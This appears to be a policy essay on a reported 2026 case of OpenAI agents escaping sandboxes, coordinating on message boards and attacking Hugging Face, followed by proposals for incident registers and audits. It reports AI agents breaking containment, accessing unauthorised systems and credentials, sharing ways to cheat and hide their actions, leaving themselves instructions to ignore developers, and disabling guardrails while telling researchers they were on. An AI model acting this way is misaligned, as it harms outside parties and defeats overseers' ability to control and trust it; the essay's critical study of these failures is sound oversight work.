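| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents in a hacking test exchanging messages |
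| June 21–22 | Someone visits the wiki from OpenAI's network, and the posts stop |
| Early July | Agents compromise an internal OpenAI system, causing an outage |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces a partial pause in training |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the attack |
| September 4 | Outside researchers and Reuters reveal the wiki posts |
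| September 16 | OpenAI discloses six more incidents and sets disclosure targets |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| November 18 | OpenAI publishes its new procedures |

OpenAI had at least two chances to stop the test before the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the company saw models getting out of their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation run. The second chance was the outage in early July. Outages usually go to the staff who keep the servers running, and they can restore service without asking whether a model caused the outage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the agents' message board was also wiped and rebuilt before the attack.

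*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Better monitoring would help with signs that nobody saw, but the late-May team did see something and lacked either the authority to stop the test or a reason to think it should. OpenAI now plans to centralize its incident response, which suggests that no single team had been responsible for putting the signs together.

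By July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the message board and about 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). These figures come from an outside investigation by two METR employees and a Redwood Research contractor, published as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The breach went undetected for more than a week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). If so, the attack was over before OpenAI noticed it.

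OpenAI's staff let a test continue after seeing agents misbehave, which looks like the normalization of deviance. Outsiders can't tell why they let it continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The staff may have accepted the risk, underestimated it or passed a warning to someone who ignored it.

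### Why the wiki stayed secret

The agents on the wiki had ordinary web search tasks, not a hacking test, and they used the site to share ways of cheating and of hiding what they did. The researchers who discovered the activity told Reuters they had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, while other reports give about 18,000 posts. The wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents made backups. The posting lasted 29 days by Mowshowitz's dates, though Fortune put it at roughly two months.

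OpenAI classified the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki posts as misalignment, and so treated them very differently. It considered the posts similar to misalignment cases it had already shared, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

| | Hugging Face attack | Wiki posts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's label | Security incident | Misalignment |
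| How the public learned | OpenAI disclosed it in July | Outside researchers found it and published in September |
| OpenAI's August 26 report | Main subject | Left out |
| METR's investigation | Covered, from June 26 | Outside its scope |

The Next Web saw a real distinction between the attack, which had security consequences for another company, and the posts, which looked to OpenAI like a research finding. But the wiki also belonged to someone else, and its moderator was deleting the agents' pages while the agents made new ones. If OpenAI had asked whether its models had interfered with anyone else's system, both cases would have gone to the security team.

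The posts stopped four days before the period that METR examined. OpenAI held that the posts had nothing to do with Hugging Face and did not belong in a report on it. They may well have had a separate cause, but investigators trying to learn why agents had built one message board would have wanted to know about another, particularly one built during harmless tasks.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Two people told Reuters that officials had known for weeks by September 4 and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Mowshowitz infers from the visits on June 21 and 22 that the company knew before the attack. The timing is suggestive, but the visits alone don't establish who opened the page or whether they told anyone senior. OpenAI did not give a date in its statement on the wiki.

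Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the posts, doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed them. Disclosure might have brought outside pressure in time. But OpenAI already had a more direct warning from the hacking test and let the test continue.

Four people told Reuters that efforts to widen the investigation met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees also said executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation and that its lawyers had pressured employees, but neither denial covers pressure from executives who aren't lawyers.

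After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer their questions. Mowshowitz, who calls the episode a cover-up, writes that OpenAI's August 31 reply left out the wiki even though one question clearly asked about such events. If Reuters' sources are right about the timing, the company knew about the wiki when it replied.

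European officials received a report on the wiki, but the European Commission would not say when it arrived. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December, according to Reuters. Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover the internal research model that OpenAI holds mostly responsible. In the United States, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the attack, and California's investigation led to its November lawsuit. No court or regulator appears to have published a finding on the incidents yet.

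### Six and twelve business days

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which a model looked for credentials it had not been given, failed to get the information it needed and made up earnings data. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to public sites despite instructions to use only local files. OpenAI also found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had left itself instructions, including some to ignore messages from developers. The earliest incident dated from October 2025, 11 months before the public heard about it.

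OpenAI announced a faster procedure the same day. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI aims to report a case publicly within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer and have no stated target. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details.

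If OpenAI had counted from June 22, when the wiki posts stopped, the target of six business days would have ended on June 30, and the target of 12 on July 8 or 9, depending on whether July 3 counts as a holiday. The Hugging Face attack began on July 9, so a notice within either target could have come before the attack or on the day it started.

Neither target would probably have applied, though, because the wiki belonged to a third party. There are good reasons for a slower track, such as giving a victim time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it. But OpenAI has promised the least for the cases that affect outsiders, which are the ones they most need to hear about. A short first notice within six days, without technical details, would solve most of this problem.

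Employees who think OpenAI should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if others overrule them. According to the Times, two employees had already raised concerns about monitoring with top executives, without result. An appeal to someone outside management would be a stronger safeguard.

People must also feel safe using the procedure. In October, three fired employees said OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may hesitate to report a problem unless they can see what the three did wrong.

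### Two pauses and a new review

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The company added safety measures during the pause, but they did not prevent another escape. In September, an agent reached the internet from a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. That was much faster than in the earlier incident, which took more than a week, but two incidents are too few to show a trend.

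In a second, broader pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Stopping training and dropping a release are expensive, so they are better evidence of a change in priorities than a new policy document would be.

During this pause, OpenAI published guidelines on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so OpenAI was not claiming to have one at that point.

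OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release, and requires a review before each move to the next stage. The review before staff use is probably the most important change, since a model can do damage long before its public release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also halt a research job, which stops its output within 35 seconds.

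Those 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, so they can't be compared directly with September's two and a half hours. If nobody notices an escape for two hours, it lasts two hours and 35 seconds. The automatic stop could save much more time, but only when the monitoring works.

The best published evidence on the new containment comes from OpenAI's own attacks on it. The company had its strongest models look for ways out, and they found some, including ways to reach the internet and to communicate between isolated tasks. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes these results and how OpenAI resumed training with stronger defenses. It is reassuring that the attacks found real weaknesses, because finding none could have meant that the test was poor.

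OpenAI would need a great many failed attacks after the repairs to show that the containment holds. If 3,000 independent attempts all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence (3 divided by the number of attempts). If 1,200 agents then tried once each, the chance that at least one would get out could be as high as 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. Lowering that limit to 5% would take about 70,000 attempts, all of them failures. Automated attackers can make that many, but copies of one model may all miss the same weakness.

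OpenAI does not appear to have published an outside test of the new containment, a completed safety case or an example of a review that kept a model from its staff. On October 22, *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* (Collins, 2026) reported that agents had disabled their guardrails and told researchers they were still on. Unless that happened after training resumed on October 1, it is weak evidence of whether the new controls work. The controls are only weeks old, so a lack of reported escapes would not yet be strong evidence that they work.

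### Weak process or surprising models?

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Axios that the incidents came from "a combination" of capabilities growing faster than expected and things the company could have done better internally. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had lacked sufficient security controls.

There is good evidence that the models' behavior was hard to foresee. Large numbers of agents in separate sandboxes organized themselves and escaped through a previously unknown weakness. They did something similar on the wiki during web searches, which few people would have thought to watch as closely as a hacking test.

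Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their most advanced AI left test environments and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge, according to the Times article that 杨 summarizes. OpenAI had the most known incidents, more than ten, and experts considered some of them the most troubling. These counts depend on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes. OpenAI's count rose by six in one day because it chose to disclose more. The incidents elsewhere show that the problem was not unique to OpenAI, but its competitors may have been just as rushed and had equally weak monitoring.

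The case for weak process is stronger, at least for July. Two employees had warned about monitoring, a team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, and an internal system had failed days before the attack. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic controls could have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI could fairly say that the events in May surprised it, but by July it had seen enough to stop the test or watch it much more closely.

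Continuing the test without closer monitoring was hard to justify, however many false alarms there had been, because the agents had already gone beyond the boundary that was supposed to make it safe. Warnings do look clearer in hindsight, and staff probably see odd behavior often because OpenAI runs many tests.

Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly one of security, when the models' behavior is the deeper danger. He has a point, since stronger sandboxes don't address why the models try to get out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blames both poor security and careless training that made the models inclined to behave this way. He doesn't think other AI companies are much better. If he is right about the training, the models' behavior was partly the result of a process failure. OpenAI's technical report also suggests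 that training contributed, since in it the company discusses reward hacking and plans changes to training as well as to security.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued that the incidents showed a need for stronger safety and security standards across the industry. That may be true, but OpenAI could have acted on its employees' emails without such standards.

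In late November, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic still feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to an Axios report cited in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. OpenAI had announced its review for models entering staff use about a week earlier.

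## Whether process failures should be recorded as vulnerabilities

OpenAI classified the wiki posts as misalignment rather than a security incident, which helped keep them out of its report on the Hugging Face attack. How a problem is labeled also determines whether it gets into the public registers of AI problems. Most registers are meant for product defects or harm to people, so nearly all of them are poorly suited to recording a skipped test or a bypassed approval.

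Recording process failures as vulnerabilities would usually be a mistake, because security teams expect a vulnerability to be something an attacker can use and a supplier can fix. But some shared record would be useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accidentally let graders read a model's reasoning, and each disclosed it separately and in its own format, so nobody can look up how often this has happened.

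### What CVE and CWE accept

Authorized organizations called numbering authorities assign CVE identifiers. A product's supplier often gets the first chance to decide whether a problem qualifies for one, but it has no veto. If the problem is already public and the supplier declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide instead. The current rules, which the CVE Program put into effect on August 25, 2026, limit the identifiers to technical cybersecurity weaknesses.

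That excludes most of the process failures at OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. GPT-4o's flattery and Claude Code's forgetfulness did not help attackers. The review system that an xAI employee got around in May 2025 may well have had a security weakness, but numbering authorities should not assign identifiers to products that were never public. The same rule would exclude the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

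Grok's July 2025 update is a closer call. CVE's definition includes conditions that let someone violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", and neo-Nazi accounts deliberately goaded the bot. But hate speech breaks a rule about content, and nobody gained access to anything. A numbering authority would probably refuse to assign an identifier. If it couldn't decide, it should assign one, because the rules favor naming doubtful problems so that people can discuss them.

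The people who run CVE have found it hard to decide how to handle AI, even for ordinary security problems. In January 2025, the CVE Program (2025) reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on which AI cases should get identifiers. That October, the CVE Board (2025) heard from its AI working group that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models. The chipmaker NVIDIA argues that identifiers should generally go to the software that loads a model, since the weights are only a static file. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in the answer, but the argument is sound for most security flaws. It would not work well for GPT-4o's flattery, because that problem was in the weights.

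CWE, the catalog of weakness types, has come closer to covering process failures. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains it, has a category for changes made to an industrial control system after someone has analyzed and approved it. Tarnbrook made the same kind of mistake when it kept training its assistant for three days after the dosage test. But the category contains no weaknesses. According to MITRE's *ICS Operations (& Maintenance): Post-analysis changes*, the category may fall under an exclusion for "human/organizational process", and experts who reviewed it found nothing to add. A neighboring category, *ICS Operations (& Maintenance): Exploitable Standard Operational Procedures*, is also empty and has the same note.

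CWE's list for AI products dates from April 2026 and has 17 weaknesses, all in products. MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* describes one of them, CWE-1426, as failing to check a generative model's output against the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". That fits Grok fairly well, so CWE has an entry for the type of problem behind the July posts even if CVE would not give them an identifier.

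People who propose a new weakness on MITRE's *CWE Detailed Content Submission Form* must state the phase in which it can enter a product. The options include policy, testing, and patching and maintenance. An entry can therefore record poor testing only if that testing let a weakness into the product.

The software security group OWASP has an undated draft catalog, the "Common Program Weakness Enumeration", that lists missing policies, missing standards, insufficient resources and problems of organizational culture as weaknesses. The draft appears unfinished, since most entries still have "xx" in place of a number.

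### Failures, incidents and hazards

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) uses "vulnerability" more loosely than CVE does. In AVID, a vulnerability is evidence that an AI system fails in some general way, and a report is one example of that failure. One entry, on gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, has two reports of the bias, measured in different settings. An entry doesn't have to involve an attacker, because AVID also covers unintentional failures.

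AVID's *Base Classes* ties each vulnerability to a dataset, a model or a system, so GPT-4o's flattery would qualify but OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test would not. This could change, because a recent rebuild lets AVID use taxonomies other than its own, and someone could add one that covers governance.

The AI Incident Database records incidents, which it defines as events in which an AI system is implicated in an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. Within two years of its launch, its editors had a backlog of submissions that described a danger but no event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* proposed a second tier for these, called issues. Tarnbrook's skipped dosage test might qualify as an issue if someone could name the harm it made likely, but there would be nothing to report if the untested version turned out to be fine.

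The OECD's incident monitor, which finds and classifies news stories automatically, has the broadest scope. It lists OpenAI's decision to dissolve its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, as an AI hazard. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* explains that removing dedicated oversight "plausibly increases the chance of future AI incidents", although nobody has reported any harm. An AI wrote that explanation, and the site warns readers not to treat it as the OECD's official view.

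The listing shows that a register can accept a purely organizational change. But OpenAI gave the team's duties to other groups, so the danger depends on whether those groups do the work as well as the team did, which can't be determined from a news story. If this change counts as a hazard, a hiring freeze or a new manager could too. And since the monitor relies on press reports, it would list a skipped test only if someone leaked it.

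### Would the EU's categories cover the wiki posts?

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. These include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web. The deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. Reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

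The attack on Hugging Face clearly belongs in the five-day category. The wiki posts do not fit neatly into either category. Thousands of unwanted pages and a struggle with the moderator over deletions interfered with someone else's property, but the damage is hard to call serious because the site had been dormant. OpenAI was therefore right that no clear standard existed for reporting this kind of misalignment, even though it had signed a code with reporting deadlines.

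If the code had included a category covering the posts, and OpenAI had learned of them by June 22, both deadlines would have fallen before the Hugging Face attack. A report might have led officials to ask what OpenAI's other agents were doing, though it would have been confidential and so would not have warned Hugging Face.

One remedy would be a category for any incident in which a model acts on an outsider's system without permission, however small the damage. This would cover both episodes and avoid arguments about what counts as serious, but it still would not cover a skipped test.

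### Proposals for reporting flaws

Security researchers usually report a vulnerability privately to the supplier, allow time for a fix, and then publish. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed adapting this practice to AI and replacing "vulnerability" with "flaw", defined as unexpected behavior outside the model's intended purpose and scope. Under this definition, nobody has to show that an attacker could benefit.

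But whether something is a flaw then depends on what the developer intended. GPT-4o's flattery would count, because OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. Grok's wrong answer about political violence might not, because xAI had deliberately pushed the bot in that direction. If a developer describes its intentions vaguely, fewer of its systems' behaviors will count as flaws, much as a company with a vague safety framework is harder to fine under SB 53.

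In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) focused on helping outsiders report flaws that companies miss. They called for standard flaw reports and rules for how researchers should test. They also wanted developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Finally, they proposed shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect, since several companies' products may have the same flaw.

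A standard flaw report might have helped Anthropic in 2026, when it had trouble telling real problems with Claude Code from the usual complaints. If users had submitted their version, settings and a task that reproduced the problem, engineers could have sorted the reports much faster. But outsiders can only report behavior they can observe, so no customer could have reported that a grader had read Claude's reasoning during training.

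Employees could have reported the failure if they'd had somewhere to send a report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) studied nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The last column of the table below applies these choices to skipped and bypassed checks, as an illustration and not as Wei and Heim's recommendation.

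| Dimension | Options | Possible choice for process failures |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Learning |
| Who sends and receives reports | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Companies and their employees, to a body that issues no fines |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Hazards and near misses |
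| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary until someone is harmed |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that the recipient can ask questions |
| What happens afterward | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing lessons without names |

In this scheme, a hazard is a condition in the system, and a situation is that condition once the outside world can reach it. The first dimension largely determines the rest. People report their own mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment, but holding companies responsible requires names and penalties. Wei and Heim found that systems rarely try to do both, and suggested building a separate system for each.

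They also found that AIID and AVID often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that neither has much support from industry or government. The people who know why a check failed mostly work for the company involved, so a better reporting form would not supply the missing information.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) is based on what an auditor has to grade. Its ten top-level categories include "Governance" and "Organisational Readiness" as well as security and privacy. Each category has a permanent identifier, so an auditor can file a governance problem without first finding a defect in the product.

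The taxonomy comes with a method for turning test results into grades. In its worked example, a version of GPT-4 never revealed email addresses from its context when asked directly. It revealed them 51% of the time when given one example of a model doing so, and 84% of the time when given three. The method rates these results 1, 4 and 5 on a severity scale from 0 to 5 and grades the model by the worst, so it gets an E. The average leak rate, 45%, would not have shown how sharply leaks increased after only a few examples.

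Grading by the worst result also makes sense for process failures. A developer that ran its safety gate on 39 of 40 releases was 97.5% compliant, but the release that skipped it may be the one that hurt somebody. However, Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish their whole method, including the thresholds, for only one risk, leaking personal data. They have not published how they would grade a missing approval.

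### What a shared record would add

An identifier helps people agree on what they are discussing. If xAI's two July 2025 changes to Grok's instructions had carried separate identifiers, a journalist could have used them to state which change the company was apologizing for.

Identifiers also help people notice repeated failures. Anthropic's three known cases of graded reasoning appeared in three separate documents, and no one presented them as a pattern until Redwood Research did. If the first case had gone into a register in 2025, OpenAI and Google might have searched their own training runs sooner.

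A reader also needs to know which versions a failure affected. Anthropic disclosed two grading errors in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, but it disclosed one of them only in a report on another model. A register could list both under Opus 4.6. CVE records already work roughly this way. Each record must name at least one product that is or may be affected, and the authority responsible should update the record when important facts change.

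A register could also keep an entry open until someone proved that the fix worked. If an entry for Grok's May 2025 incident had required a test of the whole path by which text reaches the model, someone might have noticed that xAI's promise of mandatory review covered only part of that path. CVE is a less useful example because its records should name fixed versions but don't require proof that the fixes work.

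Kasneci and Kasneci give a reason to record even failures that seem harmless. They warn that some failures "degrade correction", meaning they weaken the people and procedures that would otherwise catch other errors. Accidentally grading a model's reasoning is an example.

### Objections and replies

Security specialists can fairly object that a process failure is not an exploitable defect. They use CVE entries to decide what to patch, and an entry for OpenAI's missing sycophancy test would give them nothing to patch. This is a good reason to keep process failures out of CVE, but they can still be recorded elsewhere. When a skipped test lets a vulnerability through, the vulnerability can have a CVE identifier, and a separate record of the process failure can link to it. The CVE Program must consider changing its rules if a consensus develops about some "vulnerability-like" problem, but there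 is little sign of a consensus about process failures.

No single patch can fix a rushed review or a culture that ignores testers, but CVE authorities should assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists. A company can test a repair to its process, for instance by submitting a deliberately bad change to see whether the gate stops it. Such repairs can weaken as staff leave and deadlines tighten, so "closed" should mean that the gate passed a test on a stated date, and the company should repeat the test.

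Disputed facts are harder to deal with. OpenAI and the Midas Project still disagree about whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards. A register could record their disagreement rather than pick a side and risk being wrong. The AI Incident Database records alleged harms without ruling on every claim, and CVE has a "disputed" tag that must come with an explanation. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, concluded that uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable, and suggested ways for editors to work with it.

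Some disputes never end. Some CVE records remain disputed permanently, and in October 2025 the CVE board discussed whether a panel should settle these disputes or readers should see both positions and judge for themselves. For process failures, showing both positions is probably better, since a panel without access to the company's records would be guessing.

Company lawyers will worry more about legal exposure. An entry that admits a skipped check is useful to anyone suing the company, and under SB 53 it could be evidence that the company broke its own framework. The best reply is Wei and Heim's separation of learning from accountability. A confidential system could collect reports of hazards and near misses, while regulators and courts dealt with actual harm through other channels. But without legal protection, a court could demand the reports, and companies would write them with that in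 mind. Too much protection would let a company hide an embarrassing failure by reporting it confidentially first.

The last objection is that a register would reward concealment, since a company that looks hard for its mistakes will have the longest list. Publishing how hard each company looked would help a little, because ten failures found in a scan of every training run are more reassuring than two found by chance.

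Having several sources of reports would help more, because it makes hiding a failure riskier. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The agency also runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of workers, such as pilots, technicians and air traffic controllers. An AI register could accept reports from testers, infrastructure engineers and contractors. It would still have trouble capturing failures known only to a few people who fear losing their jobs if they report them.

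### Three ways to record a failure

Quality managers in other industries already record process failures as nonconformities, which are failures to meet a stated requirement. The company then makes a change to remove the cause, called a corrective action, and later checks that the change worked.

| | Vulnerability entry | Incident or near-miss report | Nonconformity and corrective action |
|---|---|---|---|
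| Subject | A weakness in a product | An event that caused harm or could have | A requirement that nobody met |
| Usual author | A numbering authority | The company, a victim or a witness | Staff or an auditor |
| Usual readers | The public | The public or a regulator | The company and its auditors |
| What resolves it | A fix, if there is one | An investigation | Evidence that the cause is gone |
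| Tarnbrook's skipped dosage test, if the update was sound | Does not fit | Probably does not fit | Fits |
| OpenAI's missing sycophancy test in April 2025 | Does not fit | Fits as a cause of the incident | Does not fit, because no rule required the test |

A skipped test that caused no harm can be reliably recorded only as a nonconformity. If Tarnbrook's untested update contained no error, no customer came close to getting a wrong dose, so even "near miss" hardly fits. The skipped test is still a nonconformity, because Tarnbrook required the test on the version it shipped and did not run it.

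This design cannot record a failure that breaks no requirement. OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test was a worse failure than many skipped tests, but it broke no testing requirement. A company could also keep its list short by requiring very little of itself. Incident reports partly make up for this, since an investigator can ask what should have been required.

Companies usually keep nonconformities private. A sensible compromise would be for them to record every nonconformity internally and publish, without naming employees, those in which a release gate failed or users received a version that should have been stopped. The practice would not be entirely new, because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have quality management systems, as Galdon Clavell and colleagues note.

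### A sample entry for Grok's July 2025 update

The entry below combines an incident report with a nonconformity.

| Field | What outsiders can fill in | What only xAI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Retired instructions restored to the prompt of Grok's bot on X | Internal reference number |
| Failed check | End-to-end testing, which either missed the instructions or did not take place | Which of these happened, and who approved the update |
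| Exposure | About 11 p.m. on July 7 to 3:13 p.m. on July 8, Pacific time, or about 16 hours | How many hateful replies the bot posted and how many people saw them |
| Versions | The bot that replies on X | The code revision, and the complete prompts before and after it |
| Evidence | Saved posts, the published prompts and the three instructions xAI blamed | Server logs and full ablation results |
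| Detection | Users shared examples, and xAI says its staff saw bad responses that morning | The time of the first alert or complaint, and who received it |
| Type | CWE-1426 is the nearest; phase: patching and maintenance | Any cause that xAI has not disclosed |
| Severity | Provisionally high, for public slurs and praise of Hitler | The share of replies affected |
| Repair | xAI says it deleted the instructions and rewrote the code around them | The code change itself |
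| Test for closure | A proposed test | The result |
| Status | Open; the historian Angus Johnston disputes the cause | xAI's response |

The severity is provisional because outsiders don't know how many replies the bot posted. Two hundred hateful replies would be 10% of 2,000 but only 0.2% of 100,000. But the rate matters less here than it would for a small decline in coding ability. Similarly, Galdon Clavell and colleagues allow one proven leak of personal data to justify a higher severity, whatever the rate.

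To close the entry, xAI should first build the complete prompt exactly as the live service does and run it on a set of hostile threads, including those from July. It should then restore the old instructions in a private copy and submit that copy for release. The entry closes only if the clean version passes and the copy with the old instructions is stopped. xAI says its staff simulated the threads that had gone wrong, which covers part of the first step. The second step matters more because it tests the release check rather than the prompt.

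The set of threads has to be large enough to catch a rare failure. In the invented figures used earlier for Grok, the restored block produced hateful replies on 5 of 1,000 threads without the "politically incorrect" line. At that rate, a test of 100 threads would miss the problem about 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰). With 600 threads, the chance of missing it falls just below 5%.

An outsider could write much of this entry from public posts and xAI's statement, and could test the live bot on hostile threads, but only xAI can establish which check failed.

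## How auditors with inside access could find process failures

xAI never disclosed whether the July 7 update to Grok passed the company's normal tests or skipped them. Someone with access to xAI's test records could probably find out in an afternoon. Inside access would also help establish whether Google had finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro for severe dangers before its release, and whether OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a risk tier.

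In an audit, someone independent of the work examines evidence to see whether a company met stated requirements. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a test shows how a system behaves under particular conditions, while an auditor has to judge whether the evidence is good enough to support a claim. For example, if a test shows that Tarnbrook's assistant scores 98% on the dosage questions, an auditor would ask which version of the model was tested.

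### A plan for outside audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors use non-public information to check AI companies' safety claims. The auditors would also compare each company's practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. An auditor could have faulted OpenAI in April 2025 for falling short of good industry practice because it had no sycophancy test, even though its own rules did not require one.

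The audits would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on chatbots. They would therefore include GPT-4o's flattery.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because an auditor who is right about one part can still be wrong about the rest. Two of the errors they warn about appear in the cases above. In "configuration drift", the prompt, filters or routing change after the audit, as they did at xAI and Anthropic. In "portfolio blindness", the auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system elsewhere, such as the research model that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

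The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. The costs are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What the auditor can see | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several model versions through the API, with and without filters; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; systems the company didn't disclose |
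| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, and major decisions as people make them | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
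| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating |

Finding process failures generally takes at least AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor mostly accepts what the company says about its procedures. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's tests, confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, and can conclude that the company followed its release gate for a particular launch. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

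Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit. They would disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Their firms should also avoid depending on one client, which other professions often define as getting 10% or 15% of fees from that client. That would be hard here, because a firm with five equally large AI clients and no other work would get 20% from each. Several of the paper's authors work at organizations that already evaluate AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits, though the independence rules would also bind their employers.

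An audit's conclusions can become outdated within days, so the plan times each check by how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year and review major releases, training runs and incidents as they happen. Software would monitor prompts and API behavior continuously. Each certificate would list the model version and settings it depends on, and would lapse or be reviewed after a material change.

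Nobody has agreed on what counts as material. For example, most people would have seen Anthropic's instruction limiting Claude Code to 25 words between tool calls as a matter of style and approved it.

### Auditors on the company's payroll

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) look at a different arrangement, the internal audit department, which banks and listed companies already use. A chief audit executive runs the department and reports directly to the board, which approves the audit plan. The department can use its own staff, outside specialists or both.

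An auditor who reports to the head of product will find it hard to criticize a launch. When two OpenAI employees warned that the company was not monitoring its tests properly, they wrote to executives who wanted the tests done quickly. An internal auditor could have taken the same warning to the board.

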